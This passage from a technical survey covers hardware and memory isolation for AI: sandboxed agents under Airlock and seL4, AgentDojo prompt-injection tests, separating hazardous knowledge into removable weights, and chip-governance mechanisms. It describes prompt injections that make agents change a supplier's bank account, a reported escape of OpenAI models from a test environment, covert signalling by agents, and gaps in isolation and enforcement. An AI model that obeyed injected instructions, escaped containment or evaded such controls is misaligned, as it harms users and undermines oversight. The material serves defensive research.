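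GPUs are probably a bigger gap in Guillotine's isolation. The hypervisor cores operate them, but the paper does not specify which memory a GPU can reach by DMA, so a builder would need an IOMMU or a similar filter to keep the GPU out of the hypervisor's memory. The GPU's driver would presumably also run on the hypervisor's side. GPUBreach took over a host through bugs in such a driver, and separate buses might not have prevented that attack.

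Mickens and colleagues presented the Guillotine design at a 2025 workshop. They did not build it or measure its speed, and it needs new processors.

### Airlock, a working system on shared hardware

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a similar structure for Arm's CCA. It confines an *AI agent*, a program that repeatedly queries a language model for its next action and then carries it out, for example by running a command or sending a message. The agent and its supervisor run in separate protected virtual machines. Both use the same memory chips, and CCA's monitor keeps them apart with the second-stage tables that Guillotine omits.

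The agent's virtual machine has no disk or network connection of its own. It sends requests through memory shared only with the supervisor's virtual machine, and the supervisor checks each request against the user's policy and logs it. The supervisor keeps passwords and other credentials in its own memory and adds them to approved requests, so an agent that takes over the kernel of its virtual machine still cannot read the credentials.

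Abdollahi and colleagues measured the speed on an Arm board that approximates CCA hardware. A notification from one virtual machine to the other and back took 9.9 microseconds, compared with 38.5 for an existing method. Data moved between the agent and the supervisor 51–70% more slowly than when both ran in the same virtual machine. They expect the slower transfer to have little effect on typical agent tasks.

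Similar delays would matter more in Guillotine, where GPU commands also go through the supervisor. In the vLLM test on Blackwell GPUs, each step of a model's output took about 185 commands and 4.5 milliseconds. If every command needed a notification that took as long as Airlock's, the notifications alone would add about 1.8 milliseconds per step. Software could reduce this by combining commands, but the hypervisor would then have to check a long sequence at once.

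Airlock's guarantees don't cover misuse of services that the policy permits. An agent working with a malicious host could still signal to it, for instance by varying when it accesses certain device registers. The code that handles permitted requests must also be correct. According to Alhindi, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 through a flaw in a package proxy, their only connection to the outside.

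### Giving every agent and tool its own address space

Alhindi's own system uses seL4, the microkernel with the confidentiality proof. Each agent and each tool runs in a *protection domain* with its own address space and seL4 capabilities. An agent's domain contains its program but not the model. The program sends text through a relay on the host computer to gpt-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, which returns an answer or a choice of what to do next.

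When an agent calls a tool through a *channel*, the kernel checks that the agent has a capability for that channel and then switches to the tool. Agents hand work to each other through pairs of memory regions. If agent A gives tasks to agent B, A can write to the task region and B can only read it, while the region for B's replies has the opposite permissions. No other agent has either region in its page table.

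The MMU and the kernel therefore block different things:

| What a hijacked agent tries | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Reading the bank tool's memory | The MMU, because the agent's page table has no entry for it |
| Writing to a region it may only read | The MMU, because the entry does not permit writing |
| Calling a tool without a channel | The kernel, because the agent has no capability for it |
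| Claiming to be another agent | The kernel, which attaches a number to every call that identifies the caller |
| Paying the wrong person with a function it may use | Nothing |

When an agent causes an MMU fault, the kernel notifies a supervisor program, which leaves that agent stopped while the others keep running. The kernel's checks also depend on the MMU, because the capabilities are in kernel memory that no agent can map, so an agent cannot write itself a new one.

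### What the AgentDojo tests found

Alhindi tested the system against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, and the model follows them. AgentDojo, a benchmark for these attacks, gives an agent a task in a simulated world and plants the attacker's instruction in the data the agent's tools return. Alhindi used the banking and chat tasks, running each of the 249 attack cases and 37 tasks without an attack three times.

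Every AgentDojo function had its own channel. In one setup the agent had all the channels, and in the other only those its task needed. The model saw the full list of functions in both:

| | All functions | Only the functions the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 48% | 7% |
| Tasks completed during an attack | 46% | 43% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 68% | 58% |

The fooled model made 2,095 calls to functions its agent did not have, and the kernel refused all of them through capability checks, not MMU faults. Moving the agent to seL4 made little difference by itself, since attacks succeeded 52% of the time in the ordinary version of AgentDojo. The drop in completed tasks was not statistically significant, but the test included only 37 attack-free tasks and could easily have missed a real drop of ten percentage points.

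Alhindi also replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker needed, as if the attacker controlled the agent's code. With all functions available, the script succeeded in 248 of the 249 cases. When only the necessary functions were available, the kernel blocked 181 of those 248 attacks (73%) and 67 got through.

The 27% that got through is a better guide to what this isolation guarantees than the 7%. Some attacks in the earlier test failed only because gpt-4o-mini did not carry out the attacker's instructions, and a more capable model might carry them out or ignore them. Both figures are best cases because Alhindi took each agent's permissions from AgentDojo's own solution to the task, whereas a real operator often has to grant permissions before knowing what the user will ask.

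Alhindi ran all of this on an emulated 64-bit Arm board and did not measure how fast it ran. The study shows that the approach can work, but it did not test a verified system, because seL4's proofs do not cover the debug build it used.

Every successful attack used only functions the task needed. In the test with the fooled model, about half of these attacks used `send_money`, which the agent needed to pay a bill. The capability lets the agent call the function but does not restrict who receives the money.

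### What an agent can do with what it has read

Read permissions have the same weakness. An agent that is allowed to read a mailbox can pass the contents to anyone it can write to. In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson called this the *confinement problem*. A borrowed program could save a copy of private data where the program's owner can read it, hide the data in legitimate output such as a bill, or signal by changing how busy the machine is. Memory permissions can prevent the unauthorised copy, but they do not stop a program from hiding data in legitimate output.

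Alhindi tested a case of this with five agents that handle a small firm's invoices. The email agent can read suppliers' emails but cannot use the bank. It passes invoices to an invoice agent, which reports to a coordinator that can change suppliers' account numbers. Alhindi then sent an email containing a genuine invoice and an instruction for any AI assistant to change the supplier's account number.

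The note reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and in seven of those the coordinator changed the account. No money went to the attacker, because the payments had already been approved with the old account number, but the next payment would have gone to the new account. None of these steps should cause a fault, because each agent read a region it was supposed to read and wrote to one it was supposed to write to.

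Alhindi's checking program uses seL4's list of channels and shared regions to find such paths before the system starts. It draws an arrow from one agent to another whenever the first can write something the second can read, and then follows the arrows. The program applies Meta's *Rule of Two*, under which an agent should have at most two of three properties: reading untrusted text, reaching private data, and being able to change things or send data out. All five agents followed the rule when checked alone, but four broke it once the program counted the text that other agents could pass on to them.

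Alhindi fixed the problem by replacing the email agent with an ordinary program that extracts the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, no part of the note reached any agent. This works because the team needs only those four fields. It would not work for an agent that summarises customers' complaints, since that agent has to read the complaints, including any instructions in them.

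Text can also spread within a single agent. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), tools that an agent calls one after another share the same *context*, the text that the model works from. The paper found that none of the agents it studied deliberately isolated this context, and it suggests giving each tool call a fresh one containing only the data it needs. Page tables could help enforce this, because separate contexts can occupy separate pages.

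*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer, named after the MMU, that labels everything in an agent's memory with its owner, origin and authority. The layer checks these labels when text enters the context and when that text leads to a tool call, so an instruction from a web page does not gain the user's authority even if the model acts on it. That could stop the change to the supplier's account. But ClawMMU's checks also don't depend on what the text means, and they would not help if a legitimate user asked for something harmful.

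### Why a topic has no address

To stop a model from explaining how to make a toxin, a memory check would need to block an address that the model reads only when it discusses toxins. A *dense* model has no such address because it uses nearly all its weights for every token.

The model turns text into lists of numbers, and each layer multiplies those lists by tables of weights. A very small layer might have four weights, stored in two bytes each from address 0x1000: 2, −1, 1 and 3. From the inputs *a* and *b*, it calculates 2*a* − *b* and *a* + 3*b*. Suppose a question about bread produces the inputs 1 and 2, and a question about a toxin produces 3 and 1:

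| Question | Addresses read | Output | Output if 0x1002 returns zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 0x1000–0x1007 | 0 and 7 | 2 and 7 |
| Toxin | 0x1000–0x1007 | 5 and 6 | 6 and 6 |

Answering either question requires reading the same eight bytes. Blocking the weight at 0x1002 changes both outputs, and a fault would stop both calculations. Real models have billions of weights but the same problem. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* that the same weights can hold both legitimate academic knowledge and dangerous knowledge.

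The table that converts tokens into numbers is an exception, because the model reads only the entries for tokens in the text. An operator could block the entry for a toxin's name, but a user could misspell the name or describe the substance instead. Checking the address where an answer is written does not help either, since the model can write an answer about bread to the same address as one about toxins.

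*Mixture-of-experts* models come closer to storing each topic at its own addresses. They keep many of their weights in groups called *experts*, and a *router* selects a few experts for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, has 256 experts in each layer and selects eight, so the addresses it reads depend on the text. But experts do not normally correspond reliably to subjects, according to research cited in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026). Developers have to train a model specifically to put a subject in known locations.

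### Training a model to keep a subject in separate weights

Training repeatedly calculates how each weight should change to improve the model's predictions. In 2024, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking some of these changes, so that chosen text affects only chosen weights. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed this into *selective gradient masking*, in work by Anthropic and its fellows programme. To make biology removable, for instance, they reserve a small share of each layer and train as follows:

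1. For text labelled as biology, the model uses all its weights, but training changes only the reserved ones.
2. For text labelled as something else, the reserved weights count as zero, so the other weights learn to work without them.
3. For unlabelled text, training proceeds normally.
4. After training, the developers set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

The method still works fairly well when some labels are missing, because once the reserved weights specialise in biology, unlabelled biology text tends to change them too. In a test with Spanish as the removable subject, the remaining weights learned about as much from 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish as they would have from 0.7% as many tokens (965,000) in ordinary training.

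The biology test used a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia. Shilov and colleagues needed 350 steps of further training to restore the model's knowledge of biology after the removal, compared with 50 steps after RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. Selective gradient masking used about 5–6% more computation to reach the same general ability. These models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help someone do something dangerous.

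Roland and colleagues tested a related method, GRAM, on models with up to 5 billion weights. It adds a separate module for each subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, and the operator can turn each module on or off when the model runs. In one test, they labelled only half of the training data. With a subject's module off, the model predicted text on that subject as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training. When they instead left the labelled text out of training, the figure was 85%. The 60% includes general knowledge of language, which is much of the skill needed to predict a virology paper.

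Both methods have to be part of the original training. Jin and colleagues' method, REX, changes an existing mixture-of-experts model. It adds eight experts to each layer, trains them on the hazardous subject and trains the original experts to work without them. A light version of RMU then cleans up what remains in the original weights. They measured the results with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. For biology, the scores were:

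| Model | With the added experts | Without them | Without them, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 80.8% | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 61.9% | 29.6% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 71.0% | 33.6% | 41.3% |

On Qwen3.5, removing the experts lowered the score on a general knowledge test by only 2.9 percentage points. But the added experts do not hold all of the hazardous knowledge. On Intern-S2, removing them before the clean-up lowered the biology score only from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the clean-up caused the rest of the drop.

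For the scores in the last column, Jin and colleagues did the further training with the added experts in place and removed them afterwards, so those experts could absorb much of what the model learned about the subject. The scores do not show what would happen if an outsider trained the public version, which lacks those experts.

### Connecting those weights to a hardware check

A memory check could block access to part of a model if that part had separate weights. In GRAM's 800-million-weight model, each module has 49.2 million weights, or about 98 megabytes at two bytes each. A module stored in one block would fill 47 GPU pages of 2 megabytes each. Trusted software could leave those pages out of the page table for users without permission, so any attempt to read them would cause a fault.

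No published design seems to use a hardware check to block access to the weights that hold restricted knowledge. Shilov and colleagues set the weights to zero, Roland and colleagues turn modules off in software, and Jin and colleagues delete the experts. Deletion is safer when nobody needs the knowledge, because it leaves nothing to read if a check fails. A hardware check would be useful mainly to a company that serves both authorised and unauthorised users from the same machines.

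Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, come closest to this kind of isolation. They added private experts for using tools to two existing models. Software outside the prompt marks each request as authorised or unauthorised, and hides the private experts from the router when the request is unauthorised. No private expert ran in 96 denied cases, which included attempts to impersonate an authorised user.

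The experiments also included a LoRA adapter, a more common add-on made of a small set of extra weights, with a software switch to turn it off. The adapter still ran 1,225 times on requests that should not have used it, about 0.04% as often as when it was on. If its pages had been missing from the page table, these attempts to read its weights would have caused faults. This is a reasonable argument for adding a hardware check, although the private experts did not need one in these tests.

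Huang and Singh acknowledge that a compromised kernel could defeat their system. Page tables would not fix this if the same kernel controlled them. The accelerator's own firmware would have to control the mappings, as in Ascend-CC.

Serving many users at once is also difficult, because their requests often share one GPU program and its page table. If one user is allowed to use the virology module, its pages must be in the table, and the hardware then cannot stop the program from reading them while it serves the others. Huang and Singh's software can treat each request separately, but with page tables the operator would probably have to run authorised and unauthorised requests in separate programs, which could leave some GPUs partly idle.

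Some designs connect weights to hardware-protected keys, but for a different purpose. *Tessera* (2026) describes an accelerator that decrypts weights as it loads them and blocks the host from reading the decrypted weights. It uses one key per model, so a user gets either the whole model or nothing. *LoREnc* (2026) encrypts parts of a model and its adapters to prevent unauthorised reuse, and assumes that a trusted execution environment protects the keys. A developer could perhaps give each subject's module its own key.

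Even if the hardware reliably blocked access to a module, a user could paste the missing knowledge into the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this, as training data filtering is. The operator cannot also block the memory that holds the prompt, because the model has to read the prompt to answer it.

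## Memory protection in proposals for securing weights and governing AI chips

A memory check can prevent someone from stealing an entire model because the weights as a whole have memory addresses, even though the model's knowledge of any single topic does not. The strictest proposals for protecting weights rely on such a check. Proposals to enforce rules on AI chips also need protected memory, mainly to store keys and counters that a chip's owner cannot copy or change.

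### Keeping the host away from the weights

The attackers in the SL5 draft (version 0.1, March 2026) have the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years and a budget of up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues assume that such an attacker may take over the host. The accelerator itself would therefore have to block the host from reaching memory that holds sensitive data, whether through DMA or any other route.

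It would remove and restore the host's access in the same order as Ascend-CC. The accelerator would store the keys in a separate part that the host cannot read. One key, burned into the chip at the factory, would let the accelerator prove its identity to a remote customer.

Like Huawei's chip, the accelerator would accept only firmware signed by its manufacturer. AI companies would test a sample of each delivery by trying to read protected memory from the host and to load unsigned firmware. These tests should reveal a missing feature but would probably not find a backdoor hidden in the chip during manufacturing.

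Thiergart and colleagues note gaps in current products' memory isolation and physical security, and that Nvidia's Blackwell depends on the CPU's trusted execution environment to verify code. The SL5 group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 security by 2028 or 2029, but lists the supply of suitable accelerators as an open question. Chipmakers have to include these security features before a design goes to the factory, so customers must ask for them years ahead.

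### Permitted operations and a cap on outgoing data

Even if the host cannot read the weights, it could combine authorised operations to extract them, and current products do not prevent this. Ascend-CC checks the order of the tasks, and Thiergart and colleagues also suggest *fused kernels*, which are GPU programs that each perform many steps of a calculation. The host then has fewer operations to combine, and the AI company can verify in advance that no combination leaks data. Companies could use fused kernels without the chipmaker's help, though this would take more engineering. Nobody yet knows whether either method is practical for training or for research on a model's internals, where the programs probably change often.

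The draft therefore includes a limit that does not depend on memory checks. The most sensitive models would run in a *weight enclave*, an isolated network in a single building. Hardware would cap the rate at which data can leave the enclave, so stealing a large model would take a very long time, even if every other protection failed and nobody noticed.

The draft doesn't set a number for the cap. An attacker would need a year to extract the 810 gigabytes of the largest Llama 3.1 model if the cap were about 25.7 kilobytes per second. At four bytes per token, that cap allows roughly 6,400 tokens of output per second, which might be enough for a company's own researchers but not for a public service with millions of users. If the attacker compressed the weights to four bits each, the theft would take only three months, so the company would have to set the cap lower.

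Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave. They suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they are sent. The cap would also prevent training across several enclaves over a network. Companies would have to carry encrypted disks between buildings instead, and the draft leaves open whether training is feasible that way.

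A 32-byte encryption key would still get through the cap in about a millisecond, so keys still need memory that the host cannot read.

### Memory that a chip's owner cannot read or change

In the SL5 draft, the hardware protects the AI company from outsiders, whereas proposals for governing AI chips often treat the company, or whoever else owns the chips, as the possible attacker. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several such proposals, drawing on a workshop in August 2024. Under these proposals, a chip might report its location or how much computation it has done, or stop working without a valid licence.

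These functions need *secure memory*, which keeps its contents when the power is off and which only one component of the chip can read or write. A designer could connect the memory to that component alone, or encrypt the contents so that nothing else can use them. O'Gara and colleagues say that the configuration storage in ordinary chips nearly meets these requirements, but governance would need stricter security and more frequent writes.

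Location checks work only if the owner cannot read this memory. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a private key stored in this memory and sends it back. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than about 1,500 kilometres away. An owner who could read the key could copy it to a second chip in an approved country, smuggle the first chip elsewhere, and have the second answer the server in its place.

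Licences mostly need protection against writing. Suppose a licence allows chip number 17 to run for 10¹⁵ clock cycles, or about eight days at 1.41 billion cycles per second. The chip does the following:

1. It checks the licence's signature with the provider's public key.
2. It checks that the licence is for chip 17.
3. It checks that the licence has a higher number than the last one it used.
4. It adds 10¹⁵ cycles to its allowance and counts down as it runs.
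5. When the allowance reaches zero, it stops or slows down until it gets a new licence.

Each stored value needs its own kind of protection:

| Stored value | If the owner could read it | If the owner could change it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's private key | Another chip could impersonate this one | The chip could no longer prove its identity |
| The licence provider's public key | No harm, because it is public | The chip would accept forged licences |
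| The chip's number | No harm | One licence would work on many chips |
| The last licence number | No harm | The owner could reuse old licences |
| The remaining allowance | No harm | The chip could run without limit |

Licensing and metering therefore need memory protection, but they are not memory access checks themselves. The chip stops when the allowance runs out, regardless of which addresses the program is using, and until then the licence doesn't restrict what the program can read.

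Current AI chips count operations and memory transfers to help programmers find out why their software is slow, but users can reset those counters. A meter for governance must keep its count through a restart. Flash memory can do this, but it is slow and wears out if the chip writes to it constantly. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count about once an hour and adding a capacitor to power a final save if someone cuts the electricity. For numbers that rarely change, such as the number of licences used, the chip could record each change by burning a fuse, which is hard to undo.

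### flexHEG and the Interlock

A meter can measure how much a chip has computed but can't identify what it was computing. *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEG, are meant to let AI developers prove more detailed claims without revealing their models. The main parts of the design in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) are a *Guarantee Processor*, which checks what the accelerator does, and a *Secure Enclosure*, which surrounds the processor and accelerator and detects tampering.

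In the strongest version, data and instructions can enter the accelerator only through a component called the *Interlock*. The Guarantee Processor uses the Interlock to inspect this traffic and can block it.

If one accelerator requested data from another during training, an IOMMU would check which device sent the request, the address and the type of access, but not the contents of the data. The Interlock can access the contents, and the Guarantee Processor can record them, compare them with the calculation that the developer declared, or repeat a small part of the work to check the result. Access to the contents matters because a single accelerator does much the same matrix multiplications in a permitted training run as in a forbidden one, and the difference may show only in the data that pass between accelerators.

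The Interlock also encrypts data leaving the enclosure. Before a job starts, each Guarantee Processor sends its encryption key only to the accelerators on an approved list, so others cannot read the traffic. This could limit how many accelerators train a model together.

Inspecting traffic takes much more work than checking addresses, and the amount depends on where the Interlock is. Petrie and Aarne estimated how much of an Nvidia H100's computing power it would take to encrypt each type of traffic:

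| Connection | Data per second | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe, to the wider network | 128 gigabytes | 0.5% |
| NVLink, to nearby GPUs | 900 gigabytes | 3% |
| The GPU's own high-bandwidth memory | 3,000 gigabytes | 11% |

Special encryption circuits could take over this work. The network card is probably the easiest place for an Interlock, since data centres can replace network cards without redesigning the accelerator. But an Interlock there misses all data that stays inside the server, including the weights that the accelerator reads from its own memory.

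The Guarantee Processor could also read the accelerator's memory by DMA. Nvidia's confidential mode currently blocks DMA from other companies' devices, so this protection against theft would also block the Guarantee Processor. Petrie and Aarne say Nvidia may have to change this. The Guarantee Processor would then be able to read the weights, and a bug in its software could expose them.

A group chosen in advance, which might include several governments, would set the rules. The Guarantee Processor would accept new rules only if enough members had signed them. A flexHEG prototype existed when the report came out in April 2025. It measured an accelerator's power use but had no Interlock.

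### How close these mechanisms are to use

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. The ratings come from published work up to April 2026, not from new tests, and Ansari chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. These are the ones closest to the proposals here:

| Mechanism | Rating | What needs protected memory |
|---|---|---|
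| Licences that only require companies to report | Deployable now | Nothing on the chip |
| Location checks using software on existing chips | Near-term | The chip's private key |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development | The counter |
| Licences enforced by hardware, and off-switches | Needs research and development | The licence provider's key and the allowance |
| flexHEG | Needs research and development | The Guarantee Processor's keys and rules |
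| Training runs that several parties must approve | Speculative | The approvers' keys |

"Needs research and development" means the idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Licences fall in this category even though Intel already sells On Demand, a product that unlocks features of its server processors after purchase. Intel's customers have little to gain from an expensive attack on it. A government that wanted to train a forbidden model would have far more reason to try, and no current AI chip was designed to withstand such an attack by its owner.

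The circuits can be small. One off-switch design puts up to 10,000 security blocks on a chip, each of which has to validate a licence before its part of the chip will work. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough once designers add protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

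### Slowing memory instead of blocking it

In July 2026, four researchers at Princeton proposed hardware that would slow reads down, without refusing any, when someone suspects that a model is dangerous. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, point out that access control is all-or-nothing, so it cannot stop an AI agent from misusing a permission it needs.

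They simulated an Nvidia A100 running the main calculations of a language model. They reduced one memory resource at a time to an eighth of its normal level, or made the delay eight times as long. The effect depended on whether the model was reading a prompt or writing an answer:

| What the hardware limits | Performance lost while reading a prompt | Performance lost while writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
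| Size of the L2 cache, which all the GPU's cores share | 80% | 3% |
| Speed at which the L2 cache starts handling a request | 3% | 80% |
| Number of replies the L2 cache can send | 66% | 19% |
| Access to the fast memory inside each core | 63% | 17% |

No single limit worked well for both phases, so the hardware would have to combine several or switch between them. The circuits are small, and each of the four limits adds at most about 10,700 one-bit storage cells. The slowest limit needed about 80,000 cycles to take full effect. Ma and Forzani give this as 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's 1.41 billion cycles per second it is about 57 microseconds.

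The limits slowed six other types of GPU program much less, except for one that relied heavily on the memory inside the cores. A data centre might therefore be able to slow a suspicious model without disrupting all its other work. But the hardware doesn't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one that does the same calculations.

An 80% loss means that a task takes five times as long. That might give people time to investigate an agent halfway through a long attack. It would do little to protect a password the agent has already found, because the agent can still read the password and needs to send only a few bytes, so blocking the read is much better for small secrets.

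Ma and Forzani leave it to others to decide when to slow a model down and who may give the order. The order could be a message signed by a trusted authority, in which case the chip would need a public key that its owner cannot replace. They assume that nobody can alter the chip, even with physical access. That may be reasonable if the attacker is an AI agent, but it is hard to accept if the attacker is the chip's owner.

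### Backdoors and control of the keys

A component that inspects everything entering an accelerator would be an ideal place to hide surveillance functions. In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but gave government agencies a way to listen in. People objected that the chip threatened privacy and had technical weaknesses, and it was never widely used.

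Petrie and Aarne want flexHEG's designs to be public so outsiders can compare them with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest using three Guarantee Processors from different manufacturers and following the majority decision, which should stop one compromised processor from approving a forbidden job. These measures would make a hidden backdoor much harder to introduce, though publishing a design can also help people look for flaws in it.

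Even with an open design, an official could misuse a legitimate key. A government that can refuse licences could shut down a company it dislikes or another country's data centres. Criminals who stole the key could do the same. O'Gara and colleagues propose requiring several governments to agree to any change in the rules, and having the chip enforce the rules itself so that it does not have to report its activity. They would also cover only the most powerful AI chips, which made up less than 0.00025% of chips produced in 2023.

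Sharing control seems sensible, but Ansari found no prototype for approving training runs jointly and no settled answer to what happens if one party does not respond. If the chips stop, any government in the group can block everyone's work by not responding, but if they keep running, the missing signature has no effect. Countries that import chips may also refuse a system that lets foreign governments switch those chips off, however many governments have to agree.

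### Physical attacks and delay

Owners can keep a chip in their own laboratory for as long as they like. They might disturb its voltage just as it checks its firmware's signature, so that it accepts a version without the rules. Petrie and Aarne think a capable government could probably break even the best secure enclosures sold today.

Supporters reply that the protection doesn't have to be perfect. Ansari argues that an attack by a company or criminal group has to cost more than following the rules would, and that an attack by a government has to leave evidence inspectors can find. Opening and altering thousands of chips one by one would be impractical even for a state. This is a good argument for rules on very large training runs, which need thousands of chips. It doesn't apply if an attacker finds a software flaw that works on every chip or plants a backdoor during manufacturing.

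An enclosure could also disable the accelerator as soon as it detects tampering, for example by sending a destructive voltage through it. False alarms would then be expensive. If each chip had one false alarm every ten years, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose about 27 a day.

The delay may be the hardest objection to answer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in flexHEG would replace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after chipmakers began serious work. Ansari cites a similar, earlier estimate for on-chip mechanisms of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread use. Meanwhile, companies keep buying chips without these features.

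Developers can save time by starting with software or replacement network cards, but this gives weaker security. Petrie and Aarne aimed for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks very unlikely because flexHEG was still at the research stage in April 2026. Progress in AI could also make the rules less useful before the hardware is ready. AI developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, and a meter that counts operations does not measure how dangerous the resulting model is.

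### What the law requires

None of the laws that Ansari reviews requires an AI chip to have a protected meter, a licence check or a memory access rule, and the SL5 draft is voluntary. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but it relies on figures the developers report themselves. A 2023 US executive order, which the government revoked in January 2025, also relied on reports. US export controls restrict which chips companies may sell abroad, based on the chips' performance.

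The US Chip Security Act could change this for exported chips. It was introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling, especially to China. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, said on 8 December 2026 that the House had included the act in its annual defence bill and that Congress was on track to pass the new export controls within days.

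The Chip Security Act would not necessarily require protected memory. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on the exported chips it covers, to show whether someone has diverted them. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic inspections of the buyer's site would count. Rehman argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice to work, because otherwise the owner can move the evidence first.

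Industry has disputed whether chips can report their location reliably. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could do the tracking, which went further than its public position. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

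If the Commerce Department chooses location signals instead of inspections, exported chips will need a private key that their owners cannot copy. The department would in effect be requiring a form of secure memory, even though the definition Rehman quotes from the Act does not mention it. The rule would protect the key that identifies the chip but would not limit what an AI model running on that chip can read.
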